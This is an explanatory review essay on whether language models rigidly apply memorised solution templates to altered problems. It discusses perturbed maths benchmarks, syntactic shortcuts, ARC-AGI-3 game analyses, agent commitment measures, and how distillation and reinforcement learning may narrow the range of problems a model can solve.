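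Mathematics is better suited to telling a memorised answer from a memorised method, because changing the numbers makes the answer useless but leaves the method intact. Changing the task's rules can then show whether a model is still using the memorised method. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules in 11 kinds of task, including addition. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a column carries at nine, the same sum is 63. A model that answers 62 has carried at ten out of habit. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new rule by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes next. GPT-4 and three other models of that period mostly did better than chance under the changed rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. Those models are long out of date, and the experiment matters now mainly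 for its design.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of change. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 competition problems of the highest difficulty from the MATH collection. The simple version typically has different numbers, and the old method still solves it. The hard version looks almost the same as the original, but a small change makes the old method fail. Both versions have new answers, so remembering the old answer doesn't help a model.

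Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on some problems from MATH's training set and some from its test set. One model, MetaMath-13B, seems to have memorised many of the training problems and learned little that it could use once the numbers changed. On problems from the training set, it solved 32 per cent of the originals but only 7 per cent of the simple versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5 per cent of the originals and 8 per cent of the simple versions.

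OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved 94 per cent of the originals and 95 per cent of the simple versions, so it clearly had methods that worked with new numbers. On the hard versions its score fell to 78 per cent. GPT-4o scored 67, 62 and 39 per cent on the same three sets.

The students designed the hard versions to require more advanced skills, so a lower score on them isn't by itself evidence of pattern rigidity. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 errors. They attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model ignored the changed assumption or applied the old technique without checking that it still fitted. With so few errors, either figure could be off by 20 points, and the classification depends on the readers' judgement.

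In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table. In the original version, the solver must find the probability that three people chosen at random to give a presentation are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in ten of them the three sit in consecutive seats, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the second sits between the other two. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three presenters in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 20 favourable cases and a probability of 20/720, or 1/36.

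In one response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified that all three people must sit in a row, but then ignored the condition about order, solved the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues ran the question 20 times. The model answered correctly in ten runs and made this kind of mistake in three of the other ten. It could therefore do the calculation, but only a matched control could show whether the resemblance to the original problem made it fail more often.

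The model wrote new working for the new question, but it simplified the condition and so reached 1/12, which is also the answer to the original problem. Reciting a remembered answer explains few of the errors in this test. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10 per cent of the errors on the hard versions matched the original answer, and for the other three the share was between 14 and 16 per cent. Huang and colleagues found only one case, from a small model, in which the whole response was the same as the response to the original problem.

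Sometimes a model uses the right method but gives the wrong form of answer. One original problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, while the hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. In five of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10.

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. On the simple versions, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58 to 83 per cent. On the hard versions, it turned 57 of the model's wrong answers into right ones and 27 of its right answers into wrong ones. For o1-mini, 24 answers changed in each direction, so its score stayed the same. Huang and colleagues think the example caused the new errors by leading the models to overlook the difference between the two problems. Some of the changes may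 be ordinary variation between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on the round-table problem was 50 per cent without any example, and its answer to a problem like that can easily change from right to wrong on a second attempt.

### Responding to sentence structure

The wrong working on the round-table problem is still about people and seats, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether grammar alone can prompt an answer. They gave three sizes of an open model, OLMo 2, extra training on about 21,600 statements, each linking a pair of names such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. For countries, one wording was that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. The wording was deliberately vague, so that grammar was the main clue to the kind of fact.

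Shaib and colleagues then changed the words and kept the pattern. The models supplied the expected name 91 to 93 per cent of the time with synonyms, and still did so 90 to 93 per cent of the time with words of opposite meaning. But when the same pairs of names were put into a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, the scores for the trained wording, the synonyms and the opposites all fell to between 40 and 56 per cent. The largest model was affected about as much as the smallest.

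These comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would score well in any pattern. One that had memorised whole sentences would do badly with synonyms, and one that relied on word meaning would do badly with opposites. The results fit a model that depends partly on grammar. The models evidently used other information too, since scores in the unfamiliar pattern were still as high as 56 per cent.

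The best-known example from this research is a nonsense question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model answered "France". Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. The training experiment gives this claim weak support. When random words of the right grammatical type filled the trained pattern, the models gave the expected name only 13 to 24 per cent of the time. The grammatical pattern had a strong effect in fluent sentences but a much weaker one in gibberish.

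The experiment shows that a model can learn such an association, but Shaib and colleagues built it into the training data by using a single pattern for each kind of fact, and ordinary text is far more varied. They therefore also tested finished models, including GPT-4o, on tasks such as classifying text as positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69 per cent with "in-domain" instructions and 36 per cent with "cross-domain" ones.

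That gap is hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues did not know exactly which combinations of instruction and text a model had seen in training, so they called a combination in-domain if the model had got it right with the original wording. A model will tend to do better on close variants of instructions that worked than on close variants of instructions that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they cannot confirm what the model was trained on. They tested no reasoning models, though Zewe reports that they are interested in doing so.

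If unfamiliar structure can cause errors, more familiar structure should fix some of them. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *Syntactic Blind Spots* with five small open models and four sets of school arithmetic problems. They matched each problem a model got wrong with a grammatically similar one it had got right, then had another model reword the failed problem to resemble the successful one. In one problem, Roger has 68 dollars, spends 47 on a game, and can spend the rest on 7-dollar toys; the task is to find how many he can buy. The original introduces the purchase with "If he spent 47 bucks on a new game", while the new version puts it in its own sentence and uses "dollars" throughout. Mistral-7B failed on the original and solved the new version.

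On GSM8K, the best known of the four sets, rewording the problems corrected between 13 and 32 per cent of each model's errors. LLaMA-8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 75 to 83 per cent. If the new versions really were the same problems, the models had the skill to solve at least some of the problems they had failed.

Williamson and colleagues checked only ten pairs by hand, and all ten kept their meaning. But some of the new versions are simpler as well as more familiar. One original describes a birthday trip to the circus and a conversation at the ticket booth before it gives the price of seven tickets, and the new version leaves out most of the story. Williamson and colleagues also reworded only the problems that the models had got wrong. Any change of wording will probably correct some answers and spoil others, but they could detect only the improvements.

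Williamson and colleagues interpret the original errors as familiar strategies applied to the wrong problems, but they scored only the final answers, not the working. A model that failed Roger's problem may have used the wrong method, or it may have used the right one and subtracted incorrectly.

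## Holding to a first interpretation in an unfamiliar task

Riddles and contest problems include everything the model needs in the prompt. In other tasks, the model has to work out the rules by acting and seeing what happens, and it can go wrong long before it gives an answer.

Suppose a model is playing a computer game without instructions. It sees a row of coloured blocks with a bar below them and takes the game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. This is a reasonable first guess, based on its training. But if the bar turns out to rotate and no ball ever appears, a model that keeps trying to play Breakout is applying a familiar solution to a problem it does not fit. The bar behaves differently from Breakout's paddle, and the model has this information once it has seen the bar rotate.

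A model can also keep acting on a guess it formed during the game. It might press a button just before a block happens to disappear, conclude that the button removes blocks, and keep pressing it after many failures. This need not be pattern rigidity, because the guess did not come from a familiar game or solution template. The two errors can combine. A model that treats the game as Breakout will try to hit the blocks, and if one disappears by coincidence, the model will seem to have evidence for a theory it brought from training.

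### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how AI systems cope with new problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade, turn-based games. Players must discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then use what they learned on later levels. At least two people without special training solved each game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published that May, examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent, and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common types of error.

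The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by step 4 that one action turned the bucket, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two. No familiar game seems to have misled it, so this is not pattern rigidity.

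The second type of error was mistaking the game for a known one, such as Tetris, Breakout or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates. In ARC Prize's words, "a local visual resemblance becomes a full gameplay theory", and the model then wastes its actions testing it. Of the three types, this is the closest to pattern rigidity.

The third was to win a level without learning how the game works. Opus 4.7's run on the game ka59 went like this:

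1. The first level had two characters and two targets, and the model recognised this layout.
2. It decided that clicking teleported the active character, which was wrong.
3. The level was forgiving enough for the model to win anyway, in 37 actions.
4. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. The model's theory became "click each target to fill it".
5. It kept clicking and never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04 per cent.

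The model may have mistaken a switch between characters for a jump, since GPT-5.5, playing the same game, identified a second character that the player can switch to. Either way, the teleporting theory seems to have come from the game itself. The model behaved like the students in Luchins's experiment, who also learned their method during the session and kept using it when it failed. Unlike the students' formula, which was correct for the practice problems, the teleporting theory was never true and only happened to work.

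The table shows how five of the runs differed. The last column is a judgement based on ARC Prize's descriptions.

| Game | Model | Model's interpretation | What the game involved | Likely source of the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls20 | GPT-5.5 | Breakout | Key combinations | Familiar game |
| cd82 | GPT-5.5 | Falling sand, or the colour puzzle Flood-It | Turning a bucket and dipping it in paint | Familiar games |
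| ar25 | GPT-5.5 | Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi | Mirrored movement | Familiar games, none of them kept |
| ka59 | Opus 4.7 | Clicking teleports a character, then fills a target | Matching shapes and pushing | Guess formed in play |
| cn04 | Opus 4.7 | A progress display, a timer and a conversion rule | Rotating shapes and placing them | Unclear |

On ka59, Opus 4.7 held to a guess that did not come from a familiar game. On ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went through one familiar game after another without committing to any of them or to the correct idea. That is almost the opposite of rigidity, even though it also involves known games. The cn04 run is hard to classify because progress bars and timers are common in games, so those ideas may have come from training too.

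The evidence that GPT-5.5 held to a Breakout interpretation is weaker than it sounds. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the trace, in which the model wrote tentatively that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,'" and that the central object "might be the ball". GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning traces in its scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs in a mode designed to make the model describe its interpretation more explicitly. A model that has to describe an unfamiliar game will probably compare it with games it knows, whether or not it relies on those comparisons.

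### Rigidity or lack of skill?

The fourth condition for pattern rigidity is success on a matched control. For ls20, the control could be the same game redrawn so that nothing looks like bricks or a paddle. If GPT-5.5 solved the redrawn game but still failed the original, the resemblance to Breakout would be the likely cause. ARC Prize's analysis has no such comparison. Both models failed almost everything on ARC-AGI-3, so many of the failures may have come from a lack of skill. ARC Prize also doesn't report how many of the 160 runs showed each type of error, so readers can't tell how often a familiar game was involved.

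The models may also have been bad at collecting evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that the best reasoning models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions but were consistently worse at choosing what evidence to gather. A model that never tries the action that would rule out Breakout hasn't seen the changed condition, so it can't have ignored it.

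The definition is awkward to apply to games because the wrong template can determine which actions the model tries, and so keep it from seeing contrary evidence. The error counts as pattern rigidity only if the model sees that evidence and continues regardless. This standard is demanding, but without it every wrong hypothesis a player has not yet tested would count as rigid.

### What the later scores leave open

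Within months, newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent in June, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that uses its developer's own way of managing context. The best models can now cope with unfamiliar rules in games of this kind.

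The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that memory matters a great deal. The standard setup lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard setup discards the oldest messages once a conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with its reasoning retained and old messages condensed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Its official score was 7.8 per cent. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI ran the 38.3 per cent test itself and claims a tripling, while these figures differ almost fivefold.

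Lost messages could also explain some of the earlier failures. In a long run, Opus 4.7's observations from steps 4 and 6 of cd82 would be among the first things lost. If the model no longer had those observations, it wasn't overriding them, although it could have kept a note.

A higher score also doesn't show which errors a model has stopped making. ARC Prize published a short comment on Opus 4.8, which survives in a repost, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It says the model saw objects and systems where Opus 4.7 saw pictures, but "still committed to a wrong sub-goal". ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that the model translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

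The evidence on Astra is more informative because ARC Prize also counted its actions. At its highest reasoning effort and with its developer's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It is therefore unlikely to have acted for long on a wrong theory, though it could still have considered and rejected one in its reasoning.

In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. Such a check might have shown after the first level that Opus 4.7's teleporting theory was wrong. But ARC Prize did not repeat its three-way error analysis on Astra, so it is not known how often the model still mistakes a new game for an old one. Familiarity may also have contributed to its success, since ARC Prize has made 25 of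 the games public and newer models may have learned useful methods for this format.

### Do agents settle too early?

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running searches, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to use a model's internal state to detect when an agent has settled on a course of action.

They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions that required it to search for documents, and ran each question ten times. At each step, they recorded the list of numbers inside the model that represents everything it has processed so far. They then measured how similar these lists were across the ten runs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

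similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Ten runs make 45 pairs. High similarity at step 4 means the runs have reached similar internal states by then, which Mehta and Datta call "representational commitment".

They compared this with how much the runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, for two runs of 12 and 13 steps, and 10/15, or 0.67, for two runs of 5 and 25 steps. If agents that have settled internally also behave more consistently, higher similarity should go with lower variation.

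Greater similarity went with less variation, but only moderately. The correlation at step 4 was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in variation between questions. Two other models showed the same tendency, and on a different set of questions Llama's correlation reached −0.83. On the original set, the relationship came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones.

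The retrieved documents explained much of the link between internal states and variation across runs, because runs that find the same documents tend to have similar internal states and similar lengths. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation better than the internal states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this similarity, the internal measure no longer reliably predicted variation.

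The measure also couldn't be used to distinguish a correct agent from a confidently wrong one. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that the model usually answered correctly and 0.93 for questions on which it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent's behaviour was 28 per cent less variable when it was told to commit to a strategy than when it was given a neutral instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate.

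The experiments do not fully support the paper's title. Mehta and Datta use "premature commitment" for an agent that settles on a course before it has gathered or used evidence that would change it, and they acknowledge that they never directly observed an agent reject such evidence. Ten runs that all reach the right answer by the same route would look as committed as ten runs stuck on the wrong theory.

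*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked how a model's preferred action changed within single decisions. The researchers made the model choose an action immediately at many points in its reasoning trace. Its preferred action changed six times on average before it settled on one. The probability it gave to its eventual choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. These agents were evidently not just acting on their first idea, but a model that revises its choice of action may still keep the same mistaken view of the task from one decision to the next.

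The study also found that in all but one of 753 decisions where the trace stated a commitment, the preference had already stabilised, typically 523 tokens earlier. The step numbers in ARC Prize's analysis may therefore lag behind the model's actual preference, and a theory that first appears in a trace at step 60 may have been guiding the model for some time.

### Default strategies on less structured problems

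Moral dilemmas and open-ended case studies resemble unfamiliar games in that the solver has no set procedure to follow. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at whether models fall back on a default way of reasoning in such cases. They had GPT-4.1 label 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step or working backwards from a goal. They excluded tasks that require several rounds of interaction with an environment, so their results apply to games only by analogy.

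The first version of the study covered 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 traces from people. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported that models used a variety of elements on well-structured problems but fell back on linear, step-by-step reasoning when problems became less clear. People switched more flexibly between approaches.

A revised version, with 192,212 model traces and 1,346 human ones, greatly weakens the claim that models fall back on a linear routine when problems are poorly structured. It compares people and models on the same 30 problems and adjusts for trace length. Both groups used fewer elements on the least structured problems than on the well-structured ones, and the drop was larger for people (41 per cent) than for models (26 per cent). Both also used less step-by-step reasoning on the least structured problems.

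The revised version does find that people and models monitor their reasoning differently. On less structured problems, people checked their work about as much as on more structured ones, and paid slightly more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge. Models did less of all three. This could make it harder for a model to notice that its first interpretation has stopped working. The comparison may be uneven, though, because the human participants were speaking aloud and may have left out steps that a model would write down.

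Models also tended to start solving a problem before they had worked out what it was. Reasoning forward from the given facts came first in 36 per cent of traces on problems with a set procedure and in 45 per cent of traces on problems that require a diagnosis and a remedy. The sequence most closely associated with success began with picking out the relevant details. A model that skips this step has less chance to notice a changed condition before it chooses a method. But the link to success is a correlation, and the relevant details may be easier to find in easier problems.

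Errors in a model's reasoning trace can be hard to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's reasoning was 1.81 when their answer was correct and 1.02 when it was wrong. For models, the difference between correct and wrong answers was only 0.18. A reader could therefore follow a model's consistent account of a game without noticing that the theory behind it was false.

Kargupta and colleagues then turned the successful sequences into instructions and put them before the problem. On the least structured problems, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on average, while the five weakest gained 0.8. The stronger models may have had skills they did not use unprompted. However, the instructions were tailored to the type of problem, so they may have helped by identifying that type for the model.

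## How training can favour familiar solutions

On some tasks the same procedure is right every time, and a model that has learned it has most of what it needs. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, call these patterned tasks. One of their examples is deciding whether two figures in company documents refer to the same fact. BHP's 2024 annual report gives 1,257,674 treasury shares in a table and again in a paragraph elsewhere. Whatever the company or numbers, a reader matches figures in the same four steps: find each figure, work out what it measures, line up the names and dates, and decide.

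The answer to a patterned task can be written as f(P, Cᵢ), where Cᵢ is the content of case i and P is a procedure that stays the same for every case. In an adaptive task, such as a mathematics contest or a planning problem, the solver has to choose or adjust the procedure for each case, so P is replaced by Pᵢ.

A fixed procedure is easy to learn. Pang and colleagues trained a model to match figures by showing it worked solutions and then rewarding correct answers. The model did nearly as well with a tenth of the worked solutions, or with a quarter of them randomly corrupted, as long as the solutions followed the procedure.

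Problems arise when a case that needs a different procedure appears among cases that don't, such as the puzzle about infertile rabbits among ordinary Fibonacci puzzles.

There are at least three ways training might make a model too ready to use a template. Patterns that are common in the training text may become defaults. A model may copy another model's choices of method without learning the reasons for them. And reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may strengthen whichever correct method the model already tends to use. These hypotheses are compatible but rest on different evidence.

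### Frequent patterns in the training text

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of text and receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Suppose 99 of every 100 rabbit puzzles in the training text continue with Fibonacci's solution and one continues differently. A model that gives each continuation a probability of one half has an average penalty of 0.69. If it learns only that Fibonacci's solution follows 99 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.06. Learning to spot the condition that marks the exception can reduce the penalty by at most another 0.06. Training still favours reading the condition, but much less strongly than it favours learning the template.

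Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested how closely a model's abilities follow its training data. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew all of each model's training data. The models applied two operations to strings of letters. A "shift" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. A "rotation" moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. Each problem specified two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

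The models made no errors on pairs of operations from their training. When training covered three of the four possible pairs, they got only 0.01 per cent of problems with the fourth pair fully right. If the missing pair was two rotations, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. In training, a shift had always followed a first rotation. A model that repeats this pattern rotates APPL to PPLA, then shifts the letters to get CCYN instead of the correct answer, PLAP. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute such errors to the model using the most similar pair in its training data.

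The models made a similar mistake with length. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters so that the length matched the training examples.

Because the instruction to rotate twice was in the prompt, the error resembles pattern rigidity. But a model trained on only three pairs may never have learned rotation as a separate operation that it can use anywhere, in which case it lacks the skill. The near-total failure also depended on the operations. When the researchers replaced the shift with one that reverses the string, the models solved about 10 per cent of the problems with a missing pair.

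The paper backs up its experiments with a theorem, which is less help than it seems. If B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures the difference between training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1, then

average test error ≤ average training error + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error.

This is an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be far below it. When the training and test problems do not overlap at all, as with a missing pair, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The largest possible error is B, so any result would satisfy the bound.

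Results from small models apply only partly to large ones. Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) behaved alike, as did two existing models with 8 and 14 billion after extra training on the letter problems. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to remove the effect. But the training data in these experiments was extremely narrow, whereas commercial models are trained on a vast range of operations and combinations. Filling a gap may also take few examples, since adding roughly 15 of the missing kind per 100,000 was enough for the models to learn it quickly. The experiment is good evidence that gaps in the training data can cause such errors, but it can't show how often a large model encounters a gap.

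For large models, the evidence on frequency is mostly correlational. For example, remembering a riddle is linked to failing its altered version, but nobody varied how often the riddles appeared in training. The best objection to the frequency hypothesis is that Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but did well on the altered versions, while Opus did badly. Frequent exposure may create a template, but something else must affect whether the model misapplies it.

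### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

More disputed evidence comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With three actors and three agents, the puzzle takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on usually failed this version, and its River Crossing solutions stayed valid only until about the fourth move. On the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, it made around 100 correct moves before its first error. It solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, almost every time.

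Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. They did not count examples of River Crossing or the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzles also differ in kind, since a short rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires checking both banks and the boat after each trip. The researchers correctly argue that an 11-move crossing has far fewer possible solutions to search than a 255-move tower, but someone who knows the rule for the tower doesn't need to search.

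Critics also objected to the test itself, and the researchers replied in a revised version of the paper. One objection was that the models ran out of space to write their answers. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. The researchers replied that the first error comes well before any such limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs. They still removed towers of more than 12 discs. They also removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, because these need a boat that holds four people and the researchers had used one that holds three.

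Neither objection explains away the failure on the 11-move puzzle, but that failure is weak evidence about pattern rigidity because the comparison does not pair a familiar puzzle with an altered version of it. Giving the models the full solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not let them solve taller towers, which is some evidence that their difficulty was in carrying out the method rather than choosing it.

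### Solutions copied from other models

Developers often train a model on solutions written by a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. A solution shows the method that worked but rarely explains why its author chose it over another. If nothing in the problem predicts the choice, the model may learn to choose based on some incidental feature, such as the problem's wording. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* calls such unexplained choices "forks in the road" and tests whether they reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

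The usual measure of this range is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 15.5 per cent. Given 256 attempts, it is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96 per cent. After more training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent because it solves A more often, but its average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent because it can no longer solve B.

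The study's main experiment uses chains of equations. In a much shortened example, a = 5, b = a + 1, c = a + 2, d = b + 3 and e = c + 4, and the task is to find e. A solution that works forwards from a must start with b or c, and only c leads to e. A training solution that starts with c doesn't explain why. Working backwards from e avoids the choice because e depends only on c, and c only on a, so e = c + 4 = a + 6 = 11.

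Two small models trained on backward solutions learned to solve these problems almost perfectly and remained that accurate as training continued. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models also became as confident in wrong branches as in right ones. Reordering the equations, which doesn't change the problem, could make a model switch branches.

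As a check, the researchers kept the forward solutions and added a sentence explaining each choice of branch. Pass@k then stayed close to 100 per cent for large k. This supports their hypothesis, but the added sentence also lists every variable on the path to the target, effectively giving a backward solution before the forward one begins.

A similar effect appeared with school mathematics. Half the training solutions were in ordinary language and half were short computer programs. Pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but barely fell when each came with both. The proportions were the same in both cases, so the drop depended on how the two kinds of solution were distributed across problems.

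The study also examined finished models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its larger models. Some of those solutions proceed directly to an answer, while others include backtracking and checking. The style the distilled models used depended heavily on the first word of their working. Forcing them to begin with "Okay" improved their arithmetic under changed rules by up to 60 per cent.

A model was asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where the digits stop at 6. By default, it correctly worked out that 6 + 5 is one seven with four left over, but then answered 116, the sum in base 10. When its working began with "Okay", it did the sum in two ways and reached the correct answer, 146. The first answer looks like pattern rigidity on the strict reading, because the model applied the base-7 rule in its working and then gave the familiar sum. The second suggests that it had the skill, though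 a single pair of runs can't rule out a slip. Longer working isn't always better. Asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller model correctly answered "Athens" when its working began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when it began with "Okay".

In these examples, the opening word affects the method, but the researchers did not retrain DeepSeek's models on a different mixture of training solutions, so they did not test whether the mixture caused this sensitivity.

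The strongest evidence against the fork hypothesis comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared one of these distilled models with the model DeepSeek had started from, and the distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k at every k they tested, so copied solutions had widened the range of problems it could solve. This means that distillation doesn't by itself narrow a model. The fork hypothesis could still be right, because a model can learn new methods from its teacher and still be bad at choosing between them.

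### Rewarding the likely route

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives each attempt a score of

A = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those two scores +1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce.

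Suppose a model gets the right answer through a template in 30 per cent of its attempts and through a slower, more careful method in 1 per cent. In eight attempts, the template succeeds at least once 94 per cent of the time, and the careful method 8 per cent of the time. Training will therefore reinforce the template much more often, although both methods produce correct answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so on ordinary problems the model gains nothing by checking that the template fits.

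Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
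| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss in the range of problems the model could solve. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by about three points, while pass@256 fell by more than four. Someone who asks each question once is still much better off with the trained model.

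In another comparison, on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest, the original model solved 23 at least once, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. Lucky guesses could explain the original model's success over many attempts, so the researchers read its working on the hardest problems it had solved. For most of these, at least one attempt had sound reasoning.

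Training does not always cause this narrowing. On the easier MATH500 problems, all six algorithms the researchers tried produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the original. The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored slightly higher than the original on both sets of olympiad problems. On a set of programming tasks, a trained model solved one problem that the original had not.

Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order, or curriculum. The table shows this range shrinking as training continues, but it stops at 450 steps on a fairly small set of problems, so it doesn't show what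 much longer or better organised training would do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the original.

The Apple puzzles also show that results from standard mathematics problems may not carry over to other tasks. When thinking and non-thinking models could generate the same total amount of text, they had similar pass@k on MATH500, but the thinking models did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. This doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because one of the pairs compared, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, differs in other ways too.

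It is also unclear which part of reinforcement learning would be responsible. When Yue and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, range improved slightly but remained below the original model's. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced range. When they made the trained model's output more random to match the original's variety, they recovered only part of the loss.

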